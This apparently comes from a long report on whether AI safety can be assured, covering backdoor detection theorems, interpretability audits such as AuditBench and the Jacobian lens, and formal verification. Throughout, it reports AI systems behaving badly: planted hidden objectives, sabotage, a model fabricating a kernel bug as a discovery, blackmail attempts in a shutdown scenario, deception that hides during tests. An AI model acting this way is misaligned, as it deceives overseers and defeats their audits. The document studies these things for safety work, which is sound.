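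A developer with something to hide, a dishonest employee, or a misaligned AI system that helps to train its successor might put such behaviour into a model. This matters for a safety law because assurance has to be open to independent checking, and a reviewer who receives only the finished model may be in the same position as the bank.

#### Behaviour that nobody planted

A model might also acquire hidden behaviour without anyone intending it, for example by learning to cooperate only when it sees signs of training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as an analogy for this case. It defines a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it gives a different answer on a randomly drawn trigger but almost the same answers everywhere else. The defender then receives a function and one input, and has to say whether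 that input is the trigger.

A defender with unlimited computing power can detect an altered answer if the attacker may change only a small enough share of the suspect function's answers. The defender trains many new functions on small samples of those answers and takes a vote among them. Because the samples rarely include an altered answer, the vote usually gives the original one. But under cryptographic assumptions, no defence with realistic computing power works for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that the altered answer doesn't stand out.

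Defence is easy for some simpler functions. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and singling out one rare input normally takes an unusually long series. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can spot such an input by counting the questions. Christiano and colleagues think that defences like this, based on how a function computes its answer, are more promising for deceptive models. They distrust defences that train new functions, because training may be what made the model deceptive.

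They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction. A trained network could still be obscure in a looser sense, but a reviewer with access to the whole training process might have enough information to find the trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some support to the first of these judgments. It considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on examples. If training on those examples installs a hidden rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from them, so a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way at all. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple hidden rule became easier to recover as it became easier to install. When the rule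 was cryptographically hard, neither attacker nor defender did better than chance.

This suggests that a model is unlikely to pick up a cryptographically protected rule from its training data by accident, though Kaneko does not claim this. But the defender in his proof already has examples of the trigger. A reviewer who doesn't know whether a hidden rule exists would first have to find such examples, and hidden behaviour can be hard to find even when no cryptography protects it.

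#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that provably remove backdoors without detecting them, and compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs one cannot see. Its example is a program for addition that gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct. This works even if the program gives the wrong answer for x + y, because the user never runs it on x and y directly.

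This works because the answer to one addition can be computed from the answers to other additions. The proofs by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no functions, under assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has found a comparable structure in writing software or giving medical advice, so the method does not yet solve the problem for frontier models.

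The 2022 paper also suggests preventing the tampering during training. Someone other than the trainer would supply the random numbers, and the trainer would prove mathematically that it had followed an agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also requires an agreed procedure, whereas frontier developers design their own.

The backdoor theorems most directly affect audits of a model's internals and any alignment safety case that relies on those audits. They also affect formal verification, because an efficient checker that never approves a backdoored network must also reject any honestly trained network it can't distinguish from a backdoored one. Control arguments are less affected, because a monitor that detects a harmful action can block it without identifying what triggered it. But the monitor may miss a harmful action that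 looks ordinary, such as approving a loan. For the networks they cover, the theorems rule out only assurance that rests entirely on inspecting a finished model from an untrusted trainer.

### Yampolskiy's case

Yampolskiy makes separate claims about explanation, prediction and control. On explanation, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the AIs could give. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he co-wrote, states the limit more precisely: for certain decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. That would defeat an audit that aimed to understand everything about a model. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model is deceiving its users needs to understand much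 less, but people must still be able to read that answer from the network.

*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues by contradiction that a person cannot always predict what a superintelligence will decide. A person who could would be able to make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But assurance does not require predicting each decision. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves, yet can be confident that they will all be legal if separate software rejects illegal ones.

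Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can verify and fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. According to the survey, the formal proof of uncontrollability covers only explicit control, meaning literal obedience to orders, and leaves other forms of control open. The proof applies equally to humans, since no agent can obey the order "disobey this order", but this hardly shows that nobody can safely employ a person.

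His less formal argument may be stronger. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses an interview in which he compared permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that AI systems will keep learning and eventually modify themselves. Keeping them safe for ever would mean writing the most complex software in history without a bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Nobody has done this with any complex software, and there would be no second chance because humanity's existence is at risk.

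The comparison to perpetual motion assumes that safe AI is impossible instead of showing it. Perpetual motion would break a known law of physics, but Yampolskiy has not identified a comparable law against safe AI. In *On Controllability of AI*, he quotes an older objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. The demand for zero bugs is also stricter than safety requires, since most bugs don't cause catastrophes and a second safeguard can contain some of those that would.

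He is right, however, that small risks add up. If the two example thresholds from earlier each apply to one year's operation, a 0.1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe becomes about 9.5 per cent over a century, and one in ten million becomes about one in 100,000. Yampolskiy would accept neither, because he holds that only complete safety is enough when humanity's existence is at stake. That is a view about how much risk is acceptable, and someone can reject it without disputing his theorems. Applied consistently, it would also rule out every other technology with a non-zero chance of ending humanity.

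The publisher's announcement for his later book, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, reports that he also concludes nobody should develop AI without such a proof. This shifts the burden of proof to developers, which may be a good reason not to build a dangerous system. But a research path can be credible in the court's sense without proof that it will succeed, because the EPA did not have to prove that the trap-oxidizer would work.

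Yampolskiy's claims concern all four routes, but they rule out only complete explanation, exact prediction and permanent, risk-free safety. He regards restrictions on what an AI can do as temporary measures at best. But a temporary measure could be enough for a law that requires assurance about a particular model over the next year.

### What survives

A legislature can avoid most of these objections by asking for a case that a named model, in a stated setting and for a limited period, has less than a stated probability of causing a catastrophe. No known theorem rules out making such a case. Nobody knows how to prove that no future version of a system will ever cause a catastrophe, and such a proof may be impossible.

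The objection from hidden behaviour is harder to avoid. To guard against deliberate tampering, a reviewer would need to examine how the developer trained the model, including the data and the source of the random numbers, and even then no complete method exists for checking training at frontier scale. No theorem shows whether auditors can find hidden behaviour that nobody planted. Auditors who claim to have found everything important must therefore rely on their record of finding hidden behaviour in models where the answer is already known.

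## Auditing a model by examining its internals

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only when tested, which behavioural tests cannot do. A deceptive model can write whatever its overseers hope to read, but it presumably has to compute that it is deceiving them, and the developer has access to every number in that computation. An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has hidden or unintended aims. Auditors may talk to the model, search its training data, examine its internals, or do all three.

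A developer who relies on such an audit argues that the model has no harmful aim for four reasons: a harmful aim would leave traces inside the model, the auditors' tools find such traces, the tools would have found them in this particular model, and the auditors found none. Researchers can test much of this reasoning on model organisms, models with a deliberately planted flaw, because they know what the auditors should find.

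### How the tools work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of usually thousands of numbers, which each of its layers revises in turn. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation. The model uses the activation at the last layer to calculate which token should come next. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to particular weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, even though nobody assigned those numbers a meaning.

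A probe is one such weighted sum. Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation had only three numbers. A researcher records activations and finds that they average (1, 0, 2) when the model answers honestly and (3, 0, 1) when it answers dishonestly. Subtracting the honest average from the dishonest one gives the probe's weights, (2, 0, −1), so the probe doubles the first number and subtracts the third. The average honest activation then scores 0 and the average dishonest one scores 5, and the researcher might flag any answer that scores above the midpoint, 2.5. A new answer with the activation (2.5, 4, 1) scores 4, so it would be flagged.

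Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become a big convert to probes, which he called a simple, boring technique that works. But a probe detects only what its training examples have in common. If all the examples of dishonest answers came from role-play, the probe may detect role-play instead of dishonesty. Researchers also can't collect examples of an aim that nobody has thought of.

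Models represent more concepts than they have numbers in an activation, so a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. For example, an activation might be 4 times one feature, plus 2 times another, plus a small remainder that the dictionary doesn't capture. To interpret a feature, a researcher or another AI model reads the passages in which it is strongest. If those passages are all about bridges for the first feature and San Francisco for the second, the activation probably has something to do with the Golden Gate Bridge.

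In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, including one for "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3 per cent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature influences what the model does.

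Circuit tracing follows how features act on one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". A researcher can check this account by replacing the "Texas" feature with another state's and seeing whether the answer changes to that state's capital. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

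Some newer methods turn an activation into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced one called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation there would change the last layer's activations, for the same token and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_layer

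Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's final step gives a ranked list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. In one example, a user mentions having taken Tylenol and says that the pain has gone. At that point, before the user has asked a question, the list includes "safe" if the dose was 1,000 milligrams and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous overdose.

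An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. Anthropic has trained models to do this for their own activations and tested them on tasks unlike their training, such as uncovering misalignment introduced by fine-tuning. An auditor can ask an oracle almost anything, but the answer is also language model output, so the auditor needs to check it by some other means.

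### Whether hidden aims leave readable traces

Gurnee and colleagues tried their lens on two model organisms, one of which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had built in 2025 for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Marks's team had trained this model to believe that the automatic graders used in its training had certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate or advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. In a comparison model without the planted aim, neither word appeared on any prompt. An older, simpler lens missed both words when applied to the same organism.

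The other organism is closer to a flaw that could arise by itself. Its developers trained it on invented documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and then with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers. As it began to answer, the lens showed many words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", but essentially none when applied to a clean version of the model. Later safety training weakened this signal but did not remove it, and the model still misbehaved when it worked as a programming agent.

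These results support the premise that hidden aims leave traces, but three details limit how far an auditor could rely on that premise. Gurnee and colleagues already knew the planted aims, so they knew that "reward" and "bias" mattered in a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot". In the cheating model, the signal was already strong after the model had read the documents and before any reinforcement learning, so some of it may reflect what the model had read about cheating rather than an intention to cheat. The lens also showed no signal on requests unrelated to programming, so an auditor who had only held conversations with this model would have found nothing.

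The lens also covers a limited part of what goes on in a model. It finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. At a typical moment about 25 of its word directions are active, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations beyond what random directions would explain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the thoughts a person can put into words, and the rest to processes like adjusting one's posture. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the part the lens can read, as other automatic processing does.

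Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens even when the model worked uninterrupted, and its conduct improved. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the internal directions for these words, so the words reflected a real change in this case. But training a model to say the right things can therefore alter its internals, and an auditor can't assume that pressure to look good leaves them untouched.

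### How often auditors find what somebody planted

Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate their model organism without telling them its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Amodei, describing what appears to be the same experiment, wrote that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one that talks to the model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. In one winning run, the agent examined the model's internals, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to it. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the planted aim in 13 per cent of attempts. It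 tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Winning required both interpretability tools and the search of training data. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, so these figures may not carry over to other models.

AuditBench tests auditing on many more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and presenting answers rigged to pass particular test cases as complete solutions. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models in all. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5,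 a small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
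| Forcing the first words of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format, which makes it more likely to reproduce things it learned in training but has since learned not to say as an assistant. The five interpretability tools helped somewhat on the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They raised the success rate on those models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

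In AuditBench, training that affected only what the models said also made the interpretability tools less useful. This matters for a common defence of interpretability, which one commenter on Nanda's work made in roughly this form. The argument is that developers work hard on what frontier models say, so a misaligned one might learn to say the right things while its internals still showed the misalignment. Conversational tools that succeed on research models might then stop working. One benchmark on one underlying model can't settle the matter, but the result gives no support to the idea that internals are harder to disguise.

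Sheshadri and colleagues examined why tools that turn up good evidence often fail to help the agent. In the models that rigged their answers to particular tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent ignored these and asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Models pushed towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not committed, so the agent wasted time on false leads. Tools did help the agent find a planted bias against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either of two conversational tools.

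The experiment closest to a real pre-release audit relied mainly on behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit. The researcher who judges models in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to assess all five, and he identified every one correctly. Without him, the agent singled out only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries averaged over the transcripts and obscured the incriminating ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

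### What a clean audit is worth

How much a clean audit or an unsuccessful red-team search should reassure us depends on how likely it was to find a problem if one existed. After a long run of clean tests, the reviewer in the earlier example still put the probability that a model misbehaves only outside tests at 1.1 per cent. If an audit detects 90 per cent of such models and finds nothing in this one, she can lower her estimate to about 0.11 per cent. If it detects 22 per cent, the average across tools for the hardest models in AuditBench, she can lower it only to about 0.86 per cent. To get below one in ten million, she would need an audit that misses fewer than one such model in 110,000.

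Auditors have to measure their detection rate on models with known flaws, and the 3/n rule applies to those tests too. To show a miss rate below one in 110,000, they would have to find the flaw in about 330,000 different model organisms without a miss. Existing samples are far smaller. Treutlein's auditor caught all three sabotaging models, which would still happen one time in 20 if his true detection rate were 37 per cent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 distinct behaviours. If success on one version of a behaviour mostly predicts success on the others, an auditor who found every flaw could still have a miss rate of almost 20 per cent.

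An average detection rate can also be badly wrong for the particular flaw that worries a reviewer. Using only chat, the AuditBench agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but almost never found a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Repeating an audit helps with flaws that it sometimes finds, but does little for flaws that the auditor's questions never touch. Unlike the agent, a real auditor also doesn't know whether there is anything to find, which makes her task harder. AuditBench contains no clean models, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would falsely report a flaw in one.

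It is hard to say how a detection rate measured on planted flaws applies to flaws that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, so a flaw that emerged gradually throughout training might be harder to find. It could also be easier, since nobody would have trained the model to deny it. In their own tests of the same 14 behaviours, average success ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent depending only on how they had trained the models. Nobody knows which of these training methods, if any, resembles the way a frontier model would acquire a harmful aim.

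When an audit reveals a flaw, developers usually retrain the model and audit it again, so the flaws that remain at release are disproportionately those that the tools miss. An auditor who catches 90 per cent of planted flaws in fresh models should expect to catch a smaller share of the flaws that remain after several rounds of retraining.

### What looking inside has added to real audits

Despite this, interpretability has given auditors of frontier models a way to find out what a model would do if it did not recognise a test, which behavioural tests could not do. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario in which an AI assistant with access to email learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it explicitly called the situation a test in 71 per cent of them. After the researchers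 removed the internal directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model called the situation a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7 per cent).

By the 3/n rule, 180 clean runs would have put the blackmail rate below 1.7 per cent. After the intervention the rate was 7 per cent, about four times that bound. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test. Removing these directions may also have disturbed the model in other ways, so 7 per cent may not be the exact rate in a situation it believed to be real. Still, the result would give a reviewer good reason to trust the clean tests less.

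Anthropic now does something similar before releasing models. allthings.how reports that suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's internal signs of test awareness increased its deceptive behaviour by more than in earlier models, and that Anthropic released it without fully resolving the finding. Anthropic states in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Behavioural tests had revealed the actions, and the analysis of internals gave a reason not to dismiss them as mistakes.

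The lens served the same purpose in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, the model had failed to find a bug in an operating system kernel, so it inserted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed its approach, and "fake" before any word about deception appeared in its text. An attentive reader would have caught the fabrication from the transcript alone, but could only have guessed at the reasons for it.

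In all these cases the auditors found something, but the safety argument requires them to find nothing. Real audits of frontier models find a mixture of minor misconduct, test awareness and ambiguous signals, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2's risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. According to Help Net Security, the company draws on interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, tentatively agrees with the misalignment risk rating but describes marginal judgments of this kind as "ultimately a function of vibes". A stated detection rate for the audit would let outsiders check how much of the rating the audit can support.

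*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the further problem that most of the evaluators are AI models from the same family as the model under test. If they agree that it is safe, that may only reflect assumptions they share with it. An auditor who relies on such models to label features or read thousands of transcripts takes on the same risk.

### The dispute over reliability

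In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also hoped for something more ambitious, like a brain scan that would diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, and said he would "bet strongly" on having it within five to ten years. He worried that this could be too late because he thought extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

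The published experiments are well short of the 2027 goal. Where interpretability tools did best in AuditBench, agents using them found the planted behaviour a little less than half the time. A stronger investigator would probably do better, and the benchmark came out before the Jacobian lens. Anthropic may also have made unpublished progress. But "reliably" and "most" in the goal refer to a detection rate over the problems that models really have, which none of these experiments measures. In 2025, Amodei did not think governments should require such scans, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

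Nanda replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He had once believed that interpretability was the realistic way to highly reliable safeguards, but he now thought that people who believed this were applying a double standard. They rightly pointed out the flaws of behavioural tests but assumed that interpretability had no flaws as serious. Interpretability tools have built-in errors, concepts overlap inside the model, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent. An auditor who finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one, and nobody knows whether ruling one out requires understanding 90 per cent of the model, 99 per cent, or 99.99 per cent.

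A reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could get round this objection by running only that part, which would exclude any deception hidden in the rest. Another commenter agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny piece of a model it addressed. Nanda doubted that researchers' current standard for understanding would be strict enough, because an approximate reconstruction of a model's activations could also reproduce the unwanted behaviour.

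His pessimism applies mainly to superintelligence and to a standard of reliability that he tentatively put at a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He allowed that a change in how developers train models, or a great deal of research by AI systems, could prove him wrong. For the powerful systems that come before superintelligence, he thinks interpretability is worth having as one safeguard among several, partly because its errors may differ from those of other methods. He and Amodei disagree less than their titles suggest, since both consider today's tools unreliable and want more interpretability research. They differ over whether more progress of the current kind will make the tools highly reliable.

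Nanda's own team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards work that it can check against concrete tasks on current models, a change he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). One of his examples was Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where the simple method of adding a direction to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours summarised Nanda as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. If that is right, developers can't base a safety case on complete understanding of a model and have to argue from the measured performance of imperfect tools.

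### The steps that remain

Much of the remaining work is engineering. In AuditBench, agents given a plain text completion tool did no better than agents with chat alone, and two thirds of the time they never used it. When a helper model wrote the openings of the texts to be completed, the tool became the most effective of all. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their interpretability tools repeatedly before an agent could use it, and they expect that more capable agents may need less help. A few more years of such work could plausibly raise detection rates considerably.

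Researchers also need harder and more natural test models. Treutlein and colleagues say they have not yet tried saboteurs that underperform subtly, that have learned to hide their aims, or that recognise an audit. Flaws that grow out of reinforcement learning, like the cheating that spread into wider misconduct, would be more informative than flaws installed by a short round of fine-tuning. Blind audits would have to mix these models with clean ones, so that auditors could report false alarms as well as misses. If auditors found the flaw in each of 300 models, and the flaws were really different from one another, they could claim a miss rate below 1 per cent for flaws of that sort. This would take a lot of effort but would not require a breakthrough.

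It is less clear how researchers will learn what their tools miss. The Jacobian lens doesn't read most of the variation in a model's activations, and researchers don't know how much of that variation could matter to a harmful aim. They would need a measure of coverage that holds for behaviour in general, but so far they have explained only small pieces of models, and those incompletely.

For each new generation, auditors would then have to show that a detection rate measured on test models applies to the frontier model they are auditing. A developer could help by keeping some tools out of training and using them only for the final audit, so that repeated repairs do not select for flaws those tools miss. Auditors could also build a record on natural flaws by checking, whenever one is discovered after release, whether the audit had pointed to it. They would learn most about common flaws this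 way and very little about catastrophic aims, for which there are no known cases to check.

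## Proving safety properties mathematically

Auditors can measure how well their tools work only on flaws that somebody has planted or already found. A mathematical proof doesn't need such examples, because it covers every input of a stated kind, including inputs nobody has thought to try. It could therefore in principle establish properties that trillions of test runs without a failure could not. Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of the property the system should have.

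A safety proof shows only that a mathematical description of a system meets a specification. To argue that the real system is safe, a developer must also support three premises by other means: that the description is accurate in every respect that matters, that the specification excludes the harm, and that the system in use is the one described.

### Proving a bound on a small network

Many neural networks consist of units that add up their inputs with certain weights and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A network with two such units might compute

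y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂)

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that y is the dose a medical pump delivers and that any dose above 3 is dangerous. Testing can't cover the infinitely many possible inputs, but a short calculation can. Since x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 and x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, y is at most 3. This technique is called interval bounds, because it carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network.

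The true maximum is 2. When x₁ is at least as large as x₂, y equals 2x₁. Otherwise the first term is zero and y equals x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2. The bound of 3 is sound, because no input exceeds it, but it is loose. Interval bounds ignore the fact that both terms depend on the same x₂, so they add the first term's maximum of 1, which requires x₂ to be 0, to the second term's maximum of 2, which requires x₂ to be 1. If doses above 2.5 were dangerous, the pump would still be safe, but a bound of 3 could not prove it.

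A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into cases. If it treats x₂ below one half and x₂ above one half separately, the bound is 2.5 in each case. Cutting the range of x₂ into ten slices lowers the bound to 2.1, and splitting on whether x₁ − x₂ is positive gives exactly 2. But a network with 1,000 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of positive and negative totals, so a verifier can't check them one by one.

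Looseness also compounds as networks get deeper. Suppose one layer computes the sum and difference of two numbers between 0 and 1, and the next layer recovers the original numbers as (sum + difference)/2 and (sum − difference)/2. Each recovered number still lies between 0 and 1. But the interval is 0 to 2 for the sum and −1 to 1 for the difference, which gives −0.5 to 1.5 for each recovered number, twice as wide as it should be. Every further pair of layers doubles the width again. After 20 layers, the calculated interval is 1,024 wide, although the number itself still lies between 0 and 1.

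Modern verifiers track how quantities depend on one another and would lose no precision in this example. But they still have to approximate each unit's switch between zero and a positive output, and the errors from those approximations compound in the same way.

### The scale that verifiers have reached

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual contest since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven submitted tools in 2026. Each problem gives a tool a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the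 main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

The 94 per cent success rate comes from networks that don't resemble frontier models. The largest has 138 million parameters and classifies images. It featured in only 18 problems, from a 2022 benchmark, and some of them allow only a single pixel to change. Frontier language models are transformers, which are harder to verify. For that reason, the contest's image-classifying transformers were deliberately made shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is about 13 million times larger. These small transformers classify about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. The contest's sentence classifier is smaller still, with about 4,000 parameters.

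The properties being proved are also modest. For the small transformers, the tool must prove that the network's answer for one image stays the same if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. A comparable result for a chatbot would be that its answer to one question stays the same after a slight rewording. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from that about whether the chatbot would help with a weapon.

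Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their performance. One set of contest problems uses image classifiers trained in this way. A network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 classified 84 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answers were both correct and stable for 66 per cent of the images. For the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Even with such training, about 5 per cent of 60,000 proof attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

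Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. Errors arise partly because many of the proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. An input very close to the boundary can break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

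#### Using an understanding of the network

A safety case would need a bound on how often the model fails across all the inputs it might receive, which a proof about one image and its near neighbours does not provide. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove such bounds using what interpretability had revealed about how a network works. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

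The simplest proof is to run the model on all of its roughly 17 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and Gross and colleagues found it feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. They then worked out that the models give exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Using part of this explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent with about four million times less computation. Even shorter proofs, which relied on more of the explanation, guaranteed only about 60 to 70 per cent, and some guaranteed almost nothing.

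The bounds fell because no explanation accounted for everything in the model. A proof must allow for the unexplained parts behaving in the worst possible way on every input, and for their errors all pushing in the same direction when they interact. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key challenge for the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple an explanation of a model is. By this demanding standard, even a nearly complete explanation of a one-layer network left a large gap.

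The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, has proposed heuristic arguments as a weaker substitute for proof. A heuristic argument rests on the presumption that the unexplained parts of a model are independent unless someone gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each shift the output by up to 1 in either direction, with an average shift of zero for each part. A proof must allow for a total shift of 100. If the parts are independent, the total will typically be 10 or less, and the chance that it exceeds 50 is under one in 100,000.

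The result is an estimate, not a guarantee, and someone who notices a connection between the parts can overturn it. Accepting an estimate is sensible for ordinary errors. But if a model behaves well except in rare circumstances, the presumption that its parts are independent is most likely to fail in those circumstances, because the parts would then act together. The argument would have to account for that connection, and nobody has yet shown how to find it in a frontier model.

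#### Ordinary software

Formal verification has had its clearest successes with software that people wrote. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that used formally verified components on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The components, which included the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart), withstood sustained attack by red teams. But Ammann notes that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. A programmer can also structure a microkernel to make the proof easier, whereas training produces a network's parameters without regard to whether anyone can reason about them.

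### Checking the output instead of the model

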